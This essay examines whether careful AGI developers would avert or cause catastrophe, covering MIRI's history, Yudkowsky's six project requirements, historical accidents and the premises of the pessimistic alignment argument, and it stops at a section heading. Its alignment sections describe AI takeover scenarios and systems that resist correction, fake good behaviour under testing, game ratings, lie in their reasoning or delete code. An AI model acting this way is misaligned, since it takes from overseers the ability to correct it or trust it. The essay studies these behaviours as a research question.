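# Would well-intentioned developers of AGI cause a catastrophe or help humanity avoid one?

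## The question and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including science and engineering. People who worry about AGI mostly agree that it would be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist, or of a company that ignores the risk. They disagree about a developer that takes the risk seriously and wants to do good. Some expect even that developer to cause a catastrophe, through technical failure, organisational error or pressure from rivals. Others think it could use its head start, and the AI itself, to help humanity avoid one.

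Suppose a group of about three hundred people works on AI research, and some of them find an AGI recipe, meaning enough knowledge to build AGI with resources the group can obtain. They have not built AGI yet, but small versions behave as their theory predicts, and the group can pay for the hardware the full version needs. The group believes it is about a year ahead, based on gossip and what rivals publish.

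The group could scale up at once, which makes the most of its estimated one-year lead but leaves the least time to find out whether the system will do what its makers want. It could wait and spend the year on safety work with small models, but if the nearest rival is really three months behind, the rival will get to decide instead. Publishing would let thousands of outside researchers look for flaws, but it would also give the recipe to people who would never look for them. Telling a government would bring money, guards and legal authority, but the group would lose control of what happens next, and officials might treat the recipe as a weapon. Or the group could destroy the work. Its own system would then harm nobody, but the rivals would still be a year away and three hundred people would still know that it can be done.

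### What counts as mishandling

The example group is a well-intentioned developer, meaning that its members sincerely want a good outcome for humanity and accept that their own system may be dangerous. The definition includes accepting the danger because leaders who want a good outcome but regard talk of catastrophe as science fiction have no reason to use any of their lead over competitors to work on safety, and arguments about careful developers do not apply to them.

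The group fears a failure of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A misaligned AGI would be bad even at the human level, and AGI may not stay at that level for long. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expects it to follow AGI quickly. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the pessimistic case, cites the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the game to playing better than any human in three days. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example is weak evidence of how fast an AI would master engineering or politics, but it suggests that learning systems don't naturally stop at human ability.

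Mishandling is a catastrophe caused by a well-intentioned developer's errors or choices. If the example group trains its AGI, misjudges the AGI's goals and loses control of it, that is mishandling. If a thief copies the recipe and uses it to make a weapon, that is malicious use, even though the group's poor security helped the thief. If the group destroys its notes and a company that never worried about alignment finishes its own AGI a year later, any harm from that AGI comes from a careless rival.

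Some cases are borderline. A group that skips its tests because a rival is close has still mishandled its system, because it chose to release the system, even though the rival explains that choice. A group that publishes its method in good faith, and so supplies the careless company, has mishandled its system indirectly.

The distinction matters because careful groups should stop if mishandling is the main danger, but stopping them makes things worse if the main danger is careless rivals. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* relays the second worry from the blogger Scott Alexander, that criticism from people concerned about safety will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, and the reckless ones will reach AGI first.

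All of this takes place in a vulnerable period, when someone could build AGI that causes a catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI calls this the "acute risk period". Building one safe AGI does not end it. If the example group succeeds and its system sits harmlessly in a locked building, its rivals are still working on their own, and the group must still decide what to do with its system.

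### Two answers and a view between them

Pessimists think good intentions hardly matter, because the failure is technical and a kind developer uses the same training methods as a callous one. MIRI argues that engineers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece. Training rewards behaviour that developers can observe, but gives them no reliable way to instil a particular goal or check that the system has it. A system that pursues long-term goals well will also treat attempts to correct it or switch it off as obstacles. Many of the problems appear only in systems powerful enough to make failure dangerous, so developers must solve them on the "first critical try", meaning the first use of a system capable enough that an alignment failure could not be undone. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond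 aggressively and soon, though this figure is a judgement rather than a calculation. Organisational error and competition add to a technical risk that they already consider almost enough to decide the outcome.

The hopeful answer is that a well-intentioned group that is ahead can spend time on testing that a rival would skip. Once it trusts its system enough for limited work, it can use the system for alignment research, for defences against other AIs, or to produce evidence that persuades governments to act. If that goes well, humanity reaches a stable period in which it can decide its long-run future without the threat of an AI catastrophe. Few defenders of this answer think good intentions are enough, and many hold it because they think the alternatives are worse. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats victory for "the good guys" in a race as only the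 second-best outcome, to aim for when a better one is out of reach.

Let p be the chance that the example group's own AGI causes a catastrophe. If the group holds back, let r be the chance that someone less careful builds AGI anyway, and q the chance that this other AGI causes a catastrophe. On these terms alone, going ahead lowers the total risk when p < r × q. If r is 0.8 and q is 0.9, the product is 0.72, so going ahead lowers the risk even if the group's own staff put p at 0.5. If an international agreement brought r down to 0.3, the threshold would fall to 0.27, and the same project would raise the total risk.

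This calculation is biased in the group's favor, though. People tend to think they are careful and their rivals are reckless, which lowers their estimate of p and raises their estimate of q. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the vulnerable period continues after the group succeeds and a rival causes the catastrophe a year later. And it holds r fixed, although news of the group's progress could speed up its rivals.

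An intermediate view is that the outcome depends on how hard alignment is and on lead time, which is how long the developer has before a less careful rival can build a comparable system. If the example group needs three months of careful work to align its AGI, a year's lead is plenty. If it needs ten years, a year's lead helps very little, and the outcome depends on whether the group will stop and whether anything can make others stop too. If it needs about a year, the outcome depends on the accuracy of its estimate of its rivals' progress, which it has made partly from gossip.

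Someone who holds this view can be fairly hopeful about alignment and still want to go slowly. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill says he is more optimistic than many about the risk of AI takeover. He also denies wanting a race and points to his own writing on the need to slow the intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI.

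### From building a safe AGI to calling for a halt

MIRI now argues for the pessimistic answer more forcefully than almost anyone, but it originally planned to be the well-intentioned developer itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI writes that its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission on MIRI's tax form from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for benevolent. He assumed at first that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so speed and safety did not seem to conflict.

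Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and the institute moved most of its research to what is now called alignment, though it did not yet give up on building AGI. His 2001 *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought a benevolent AI would need.

By 2013, the year the institute became MIRI, its leaders disagreed about how far it should commit to building AGI itself. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) records a compromise between Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, over the institute's bylaws. The new text said that the institute would do research, raise awareness, advise others and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane goals. Muehlhauser hoped that building one would never be necessary, and noted that few people gave a nonprofit much chance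 of doing it first. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a functional equivalent, building it.

People disagree about how central the plan was. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), one participant who had spent about a decade around MIRI's researchers remembered a different strategy, which was to make technical progress on alignment, build a research field, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the decisions. After rereading the old debates, he granted that some people had argued for simply going ahead and building the AI.

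Wei Dai, who began arguing against the plan in 2004, thinks it was bad even if alignment turned out to be easy. Dai argues that a small team could not find every hidden safety problem in time, so it could never be justifiably confident enough to switch the system on. A team cautious enough to see this would never launch, making the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless. Dai adds that success would have given a few people world-altering power that most of the world, if informed, would not have trusted them with.

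This argument about mishandling depends only on how much a small group can know, not on the technical difficulty of alignment. It is weakest where the group can bring in outside scrutiny before it acts, which is hard to combine with secrecy and a one-year lead.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied in the same discussion that listing the plan's faults doesn't settle whether to pursue it, because its supporters already thought it was a very bad plan and believed every other plan was worse. He thinks someone will eventually build superintelligence, and that a more democratic international project would have the same blind spots and give its key staff the same kind of power. Dai had instead proposed raising human intelligence first, for instance through embryo selection, while trying to delay AI. Byrnes doubts this would help, because a world with more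 geniuses would advance dangerous AI as fast as safe AI.

They also disagree about whether MIRI has already done harm. Dai holds that the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, reportedly first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Byrnes replies that giving talks about superintelligence and trying to build it are separate decisions, and that only the talks and introductions plausibly sped anyone up. That distinction seems right, but a well-intentioned group that warns people about a powerful technology also advertises it, and the example group will face the same difficulty if it tells a government.

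MIRI's confidence fell in stages. In 2017 its leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive soon, but they still hoped that a careful project could use an aligned AGI of limited abilities to end the danger. By 2020, by its own account, MIRI had become pessimistic that its research or the wider field's would produce results in time. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, it turned to public communication and to seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had lost hope in a timely technical solution, and they had not expected the public and policymakers to take the warnings as seriously as they did. MIRI's governance team drafted such an agreement in 2025, and the institute now wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem.

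MIRI's leaders changed their minds about how hard the problem was and about what politics could achieve, neither of which required them to think worse of developers' motives. This history is limited evidence on the main question, since MIRI never had a recipe for AGI and so never faced the example group's choice.

### A small team or a large company

Yudkowsky's early picture, in which a small team builds AGI, still has defenders. In June 2025 Byrnes described a future in which large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, never reach AGI and some group finds a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He guesses that training a human-level system of this kind from scratch would take about as much computing power as one consumer gaming chip provides. Once the new method first does something impressive, he expects superintelligence to take perhaps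 0 to 30 more person-years of research. The method might go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most, and conceivably in almost no time.

For the example group of 300 people, 30 person-years is about five weeks' work. Byrnes contrasts his figure with the one from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems come to do most of the research themselves. *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years, and even one million would take 300 people more than three thousand years. On that estimate, no group of this size could get from AGI to superintelligence without handing nearly all the work to its AI, and its members would at least know they were doing so.

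Byrnes supports his guess by pointing to the brain. One human brain design, specified by a fairly small genome, learned to farm, do science and build rockets, so a compact and powerful learning algorithm must exist. A common objection is that if a far better method were within reach, someone would already have found a weaker version and made money from it. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, and he does not know when this one would come, though he tends to say 5 to 25 years. He also admits he could be wrong about language models. The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that a small team will find it before anyone else has something comparable, or that the last steps will be so short.

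If Byrnes is right, the example group would make its decision almost alone. It would have almost no weaker versions of the system to learn from, because the system would go from a curiosity to a superintelligence so quickly. Governments could not find the group by watching for large data centres. Its lead would last only as long as it kept its method secret, since tens of thousands of groups and individuals could train such a system once the method was public. He thinks that even a group far ahead that deliberately went slowly would gain months, not years.

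Today's leading developers, by contrast, are large companies whose stated goal is AI that can do anything a human can do. They pursue it with expensive hardware, in view of customers, governments and each other. They sell each generation of systems before building the next, so they and outsiders can watch for trouble in weaker models. The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 are evidence of a kind that Byrnes's small team would never have. This visibility also lets each company see how close its rivals are. A chief executive who wants to spend six months on safety knows which rivals will use that time to catch up, and so do the company's investors and staff.

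## What a project needs besides good intentions

A chief executive who sincerely wants those six months may still not get them. The board may refuse, a researcher may publish the key idea in the meantime, or the safety team may spend the time on the wrong problem. In 2017 an AI researcher asked what qualities a good AGI project would have. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which Yudkowsky wrote in reply and MIRI published in 2022, lists six: trustworthy command, research closure, strong operational security, commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset" and enough resources. Yudkowsky described several grades of performance on each, from "token" upwards, and thought that no project at the time was adequate overall or close to it.

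His grades depend on his expectation that a project that reached AGI would spend at least a year unable to use it safely, even for the single task of stopping other projects from destroying the world. During that time, anyone with the code could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and cause the catastrophe at once. Someone who expects alignment to be easier, or stolen code to be less dangerous, can accept lower standards on several of the six.

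### The six requirements

Trustworthy command concerns the people who control the AGI, in law and in practice. It is adequate when all of them, including every board member, understand that alignment is difficult and dangerous. The board should not object if the technical leaders keep a way to erase the disks, in case the board suddenly decides to give the AI away. Yudkowsky wants to rule out leaders who have good values but a mistaken theory. His example is Google co-founder Larry Page, whom he describes as rightly concerned for any sentient being, biological or digital, but wrongly convinced that AGI will be friendly without special effort. Such a leader might oppose alignment work as an attempt to keep the AI in chains. The drawback of the erasure rule is that it lets a few engineers overrule the only people with formal authority over them.

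Research closure is the ability to keep ideas inside the project. It is adequate when everyone there agrees with the policy and people learn only what they need for their own work. Without it, researchers publish by habit, and Yudkowsky guesses that a rival with the leaked ideas could build a dangerous AGI with a tenth of the labour. One reader commented on the published version that secrecy encourages groupthink, and that each extra person who understands the work might notice that the group is about to do something stupid. The objection is serious if the main danger is a hidden flaw, as Wei Dai thinks, because closure then protects the group's lead by keeping out the people most likely to find the flaw.

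Operational security, which guards against theft, is adequate when a major government could not quietly take the code without an unusual effort. At that level, staff pass checks like those for a government security clearance, and the AGI runs in a guarded room on machines with no outside connection. Companies that sell access to their models over the internet could keep only their unreleased systems in such a room. Another reader pointed out that guards also cannot stop a researcher from resigning and joining a competitor.

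The resources requirement covers money, computing power and talent, which are meant to give the project time for safety work. In his summary, Yudkowsky asks for a lead of at least one year, but his "adequate" grade requires two years, with no obvious way for competitors to catch up even if they try. The example group has only a one-year lead, so it would not reach that grade.

Commitment to the common good is the only one of the six requirements about motives. It is adequate when the project's leaders and staff aim in the long run for something like "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. In the short run, they must also hold back from much that seems good to them, because their first priority is to avoid destroying humanity themselves. This requirement guards against a project that succeeds technically and then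 uses its power badly. Yudkowsky expects the operators of the first AGI to hold a veto over every later use of such systems, including any attempt to build a better one, so a narrow-minded group could do permanent harm. He still considers this requirement easier to satisfy fully than the others, although a mission statement is not enough.

If a project needs to meet all six requirements and has an 80% chance of meeting each, independently of the rest, its chance of meeting them all is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Making its good motives certain raises this only to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% is invented, and the requirements aren't independent, since a board that understands the danger will probably also pay for guards. A project might also survive falling short on one of them. But people who choose which developer to support mainly by its sincerity are considering only a small part of the problem.

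The requirements also conflict. Militaries have the best security, but a project that gets military security will probably have to answer to the state that provides it, and Yudkowsky doubts that the state's leaders would be trustworthy commanders. Merging projects doesn't solve this, because the merged project meets each requirement only as well as the weaker of the original projects did. If one lab screens all its staff and the other doesn't, the merged lab has unscreened staff. For similar reasons, Yudkowsky advises against trying to create a single worldwide project, which he expects would become one more competitor building unaligned AGI.

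### Who can recognise an alignment mindset

The remaining requirement relies on a distinction from computer security between "ordinary paranoia" and a "security mindset". Someone with ordinary paranoia guards against the attacks they can imagine, for instance by encrypting a file of passwords in case a thief steals it. Someone with a security mindset expects attacks that nobody has imagined, so they want safety to depend on a few assumptions that they can state and check. They would redesign the system so that it never stores the passwords.

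Yudkowsky considers a project's alignment mindset adequate when its technical lead thinks this way about AGI, has already devised deep new safety measures, and has almost unlimited authority inside the organisation. Everyone else on the project must expect alignment to be extremely hard. The project must also aim for a minimal aligned AGI, with only the capabilities needed to end the vulnerable period, write down the assumptions behind its safety case, and keep checking whether they are true. He thinks a team without all this will fail because of a problem it hasn't noticed, even after fixing all the others.

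He calls the difficulty of this requirement "the real killer". A project can buy computers and hire guards, but he knows of no clear instructions that would help someone without the mindset to acquire it. Hiring an expert doesn't solve this, he argues, citing the programmer and investor Paul Graham's observation that managers with no taste in design can't tell which designers are good. Similarly, people with ordinary paranoia may not recognise someone who thinks more deeply about danger than they do. People without even ordinary paranoia can't tell a useful warning from an executive's empty talk about safety, and they tend not to notice that anything is missing. He therefore expects almost any rich organisation or government persuaded to start an AGI project to lack the mindset.

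In 2017 he thought a project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. He didn't rule out a project led by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose plan he thought would take far too many resources but considered deep. Otherwise he advised starting with a brilliant computer security researcher rather than a brilliant machine learning researcher. He doubted that a written plan could be enough, because some of its ideas would turn out to be wrong and someone would have to notice before they caused a disaster.

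Graham's paradox applies to this remedy too. A board that can't recognise deep thinking about alignment can't tell whether Yudkowsky does it, or choose between him and an equally confident expert who disagrees. If he tells a company that it lacks the mindset, the company can't tell whether it has a real deficiency or merely a different opinion. MIRI's record doesn't help, since its leaders lost confidence that their research would produce results in time.

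This doesn't show that he is wrong. Patients can't follow a surgeon's reasoning either, but they can compare survival rates. Cryptographers let strangers attack a new cipher for years before anyone relies on it. Nobody can build a similar record of first critical tries, because one failure would end the record.

Outsiders can still check parts of the standard. They can ask whether a company has written down the assumptions behind its safety claims, and whether its head of safety has ever stopped a launch. They could ask the safety staff to predict how the next model will misbehave, and score the predictions afterwards. A company that fails these checks almost certainly lacks the depth Yudkowsky has in mind, though one that passes could lack it too.

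### How a careful project gets worse

Even if the example group meets all six requirements when it finds its recipe, it has to keep meeting them while it pays for hardware, hires people and watches its rivals.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that wanted to work without needing to make financial returns. By 2019 it needed far more capital to keep up with better-funded rivals, so it let investors earn capped profits. Some of its safety-minded staff later left to found Anthropic, which was meant to concentrate more on safety, but Anthropic also decided that it had to sell products. All of this could have happened without bad motives, because adequate resources cost more than donors will give, and people who invest billions want products to sell and some influence over how the project is run.

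Selling products brings deadlines too. Boeing was hurrying to match a more fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus when it added a new flight-control system to its 737 MAX without adequate testing or pilot training. Two crashes a few months apart killed 346 people. But state ownership doesn't prevent accidents either. In 1979, a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk, which faced no commercial pressure, released anthrax spores because of poor maintenance and a procedural failure, killing at least 66 people.

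Standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a fault that its engineers had known about for years. All seven astronauts died. Hot gas was eroding the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design allowed for no erosion, but when engineers first found some, they studied it, concluded that the seal had held with room to spare, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When they found more erosion after later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, and she found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules.

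The same could happen at an AI company. Suppose an agent in a test does something its instructions forbid. Staff investigate, find that it did no harm, add a safeguard and close the case. When the next model does something slightly worse, they compare it with the previous incident rather than with the rule that this should never happen.

Risk accumulates with each release even if the standard stays the same. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that a 2% chance of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI, and warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

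The people who decide whether a system is ready have often spent years building it, and their income and reputation may depend on the answer. They can get it wrong without lying, just by checking alarming results for errors and accepting reassuring ones at once. Good intentions can make this bias worse. A developer who believes its rivals are reckless will see delay as a danger to humanity, and so will have a moral as well as a financial reason to believe its own system is safe.

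Warnings also have to reach leaders who can understand them. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. Their data were suggestive but incomplete. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and the engineers' own managers then overruled it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68 flights.

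### Whether good organisations can prevent accidents

Managers who listened to their engineers might have saved Challenger, but Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, argues in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't follow at the time, which Perrow calls interactive complexity. These technologies are also "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag hung over the lights showing valve positions in the emergency water supply, so the operators didn't see that a critical valve was closed. The tag was trivial by itself, but together with other faults it contributed to a partial meltdown.

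Perrow doesn't consider extra safety equipment a reliable answer, because it adds more parts that can interact. He doesn't consider better management one either, because complexity requires giving the people on the spot freedom to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to carry out drilled orders immediately.

Good intentions did not prevent a small accident at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a coding mistake that reversed a reward, so that a model learned to produce whatever human raters liked least. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the mistake also reversed a penalty for unnatural text, and the model stayed fluent. As a safety measure, raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write it. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after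 it had finished.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, thought Perrow was too pessimistic. From the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which run complex, fast-moving systems with few serious accidents. People there report their own mistakes without fear of punishment and treat a near miss as evidence of a fault rather than proof that the system works. On a carrier, authority passes in busy moments from senior officers to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The same organisation therefore uses both styles that Perrow thought incompatible.

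In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. None had ever exploded by accident, which seemed to support the Berkeley view. Sagan found a long series of near misses, some caused by the safety arrangements themselves. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the Thule base in Greenland. If communications with the base failed, the crew was supposed to check whether its early-warning radar was still standing. An explosion there could have looked like the Soviet attack the crew was watching for. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better, and that luck explained part of the good record.

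Both theories are hard to apply to AGI. Carrier crews become reliable through thousands of landings, in aircraft that other people already understand. An AGI developer changes its technology with every generation and may get no second attempt at the most dangerous step. No safe record can refute Perrow's theory, since the accident may not have happened yet, and the theory doesn't predict how large accidents will be. Tight coupling is also partly a choice. A project with a long lead can stop and investigate when something looks wrong, unless it lets thousands of AI agents act faster than people can read their logs.

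High-reliability engineering is the practice of building machines that must work the first time. Engineers first write down exactly what the machine must do in every condition it will meet. They learn enough about each part to predict how it will behave, then test the part under the heat, radiation or vibration it will face. If a measurement differs from the prediction, even harmlessly, they treat the difference as a sign of something they haven't understood. For example, engineers could test a sensor for NASA's Parker Solar Probe on the ground, but it then had to work in the Sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could repair it.

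This method fails at its first step for AGI. A company that asks an AGI to found and run a business wants it to do things that nobody has thought of, so nobody can list the right action for each situation. Developers could specify what the system must never do, such as break the law, but they don't know how to predict from its inner workings whether it will obey in unfamiliar circumstances. Testing alone can't settle this, just as you learn little about how brakes work on ice by testing them on a dry road. The method is still useful for the equipment around the AI, such as access controls and shutdown systems, which developers would need even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

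### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also had a one-shot problem. The physicist Edward Teller worried that an explosion might heat the air enough to start a nuclear fusion reaction that would spread around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he raised this with other physicists, including Hans Bethe, the head of the project's theoretical division.

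Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in August 1946. When nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, they release energy that heats the air around them, while hot electrons give off radiation that carries energy away. The reaction can spread only if the heating outpaces the losses. Where the physicists didn't know a number, they chose one that made the reaction more likely to spread. They assumed that nuclei with enough energy to touch would always fuse, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the figure for the most energetic of the common reactions. Even so, the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, where losses were 1.6 times gains.

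A factor of 1.6 is not much when the whole planet is at stake, but no bomb could come near those conditions. The hot region would have to be large enough to trap the particles released by fusion, which travel about 57 metres in air. A sphere of that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, these nuclei have an average energy of 15 MeV each, or 6 × 10³² MeV altogether. A kilogram of plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if all of it splits, so heating the nuclei alone would take more than a million kilograms. The physicists also estimated that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available for this, which raises the requirement to more than 100 million kilograms. Roughly one kilogram split in the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. There was a further protection for far larger bombs, because the hot electrons would also lose energy to light passing through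 the air, according to the report as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

The report ends less confidently, calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking. Häggström sees this as a precedent for AI companies. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and it released the model anyway. Häggström presents the physicists' doubts as unresolved before Trinity, but they wrote their report a year after the test. What they knew beforehand is less clear. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be for a later hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations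 from known facts.

The episode gives some support to the hopeful view, because physicists under wartime pressure took a strange and frightening possibility seriously, found the right way to analyse it, and reached the correct answer. But a few people also decided, in secret, how much risk to accept for everyone else. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled that they would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million, though there are reasons to doubt his account.

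Even a figure that low is only as good as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), where they split the chance of a disaster into two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose an apparently sound argument puts the chance of disaster at Compton's figure of three in a million. Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster in those cases is 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw then adds ten in a million to the risk, more than three times the calculated figure. When the calculated risk is this low, the main question is how often careful experts make mistakes they can't see.

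The comparison with AGI fails because the physicists could put an upper limit on the danger. They knew which nuclei were in the air and could use well-tested laws to calculate how fast hot matter loses energy. Alignment researchers have no equation for the worst goal a trained system might acquire, whatever its makers intended. OpenAI's statement about GPT-4 rested on tests in which the model had failed to do something, which is much weaker evidence than a calculated limit. Unlike nitrogen, an AI may also behave differently when it is being tested.

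### Castle Bravo

Less than nine years after Trinity, weapon designers from the same laboratory made the kind of mistake that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg have in mind. On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the predicted yield at 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts it at 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, two to three times the prediction.

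The fuel was lithium deuteride, which was new to these weapons. About 40% of its lithium was the isotope lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium fuses very easily. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which the designers wrongly assumed would contribute almost nothing. The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* explains that neutrons from the explosion turned the lithium-7 into tritium as well, so it also fed the explosion. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, and Los Alamos National Laboratory lists nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat among the people the fallout irradiated.

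This is better evidence for the pessimists than the ignition calculation is for the optimists. The designers had good theories and years of experience with nuclear tests, and they had a strong reason to get the yield right because people on their own side were within reach of the fallout. Their error was to leave out a reaction, so rechecking the arithmetic or using cautious values for the reactions they had included wouldn't have helped. "Lithium-7 will contribute almost nothing" is the sort of assumption that Yudkowsky wants a project to write down and check, and physicists could have found the error by firing fast neutrons at a sample in a laboratory.

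But the bomb had a fixed amount of fuel, and the explosion ended when it ran out. The designers survived, worked out what had happened and could correct their later predictions. An AGI with goals its developers failed to foresee might keep acting, gain resources and prevent them from correcting it. However, AI developers can start with weaker systems, which helps if those have the same faults as stronger ones, whereas the designers of Shrimp first tried their new fuel in a bomb of several megatons.

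## Whether the first dangerous system can be made safe

Pessimists doubt that practice on weaker systems will be enough, because they expect the worst faults to appear, or to start to matter, in a system that is already strong enough to take control from humanity. Their technical argument has four premises:

1. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
2. Good behaviour in weaker systems, or under test, need not carry over to a system that is able to take over.
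3. If that system has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
4. Developers do not understand their systems well enough to succeed without trial and error.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page of the book's online supplement, they conclude that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people build superintelligence, because an AI doesn't automatically adopt its developers' preferences.

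None of the premises is about the developer's motives, so the argument applies to the example group as much as to a careless company. The group can hope to succeed only if at least one premise is false or weaker than it sounds.

### Do AI systems learn the goals their makers intend?

A developer gives a task to a network of billions of adjustable numbers. A program or a human rater grades the result, and an algorithm changes the numbers slightly in the direction that would have raised the grade. After enough repetitions, the network performs well. But the grade depends only on what the system does, so training can't distinguish between two systems that do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose a company trains a support assistant on customers' ratings. An assistant that aims to solve problems and one that aims for high ratings will usually behave the same way, but they will differ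 when a customer would be happier with a comforting falsehood.

Developers also can't safely produce every example they would like to train on. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) points out that nobody can let an AGI kill people in order to penalise it for doing so. Developers have to train on substitutes and hope that what the system learns carries over to real situations. Pessimists often compare training with evolution, which favoured traits that left more descendants but produced humans who care about food, sex and friendship, and who use contraception.

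However, today's models usually do roughly what their makers want. *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* argues that if the traditional picture were right, they would cheat on their tasks far more than they do. It adds that nobody has seen them scheming to take over the world, even though they would still struggle to hide such schemes in the reasoning they write out before answering. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that hundreds of millions of people wouldn't use these systems if developers couldn't shape them. He thinks developers have much more control over a model than parents have over a child.

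Christiano considers evolution a weak analogy, because developers can choose what to select for. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks that breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely produce humans who were both, across today's range of human behaviour. If the smartest of those friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme, it might not break down until far beyond present human abilities.

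Breeders also judge dogs by their behaviour, though. Thousands of years of breeding have made most dogs friendly to people, but no dog could realistically have replaced its owner. Christiano accepts that, above some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would behave well in training, because good behaviour preserves their influence. Good behaviour is therefore better evidence of a weak model's goals than of a strong model's, because a strong model would be more able to fake it.

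The first premise is only that training is unreliable, and the evidence supports that. One participant in the discussion of Barak's review wanted developers to show that they could nearly eliminate failures in current models, including lying in written reasoning and deleting code, before they built stronger ones. The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 make this a reasonable request. But a method that worked nine times in ten would also be unreliable, and the example group might accept those odds if its rivals were worse. Failure is nearly certain only if the methods that work now will stop working when it matters.

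### From a weak system to one that could take over

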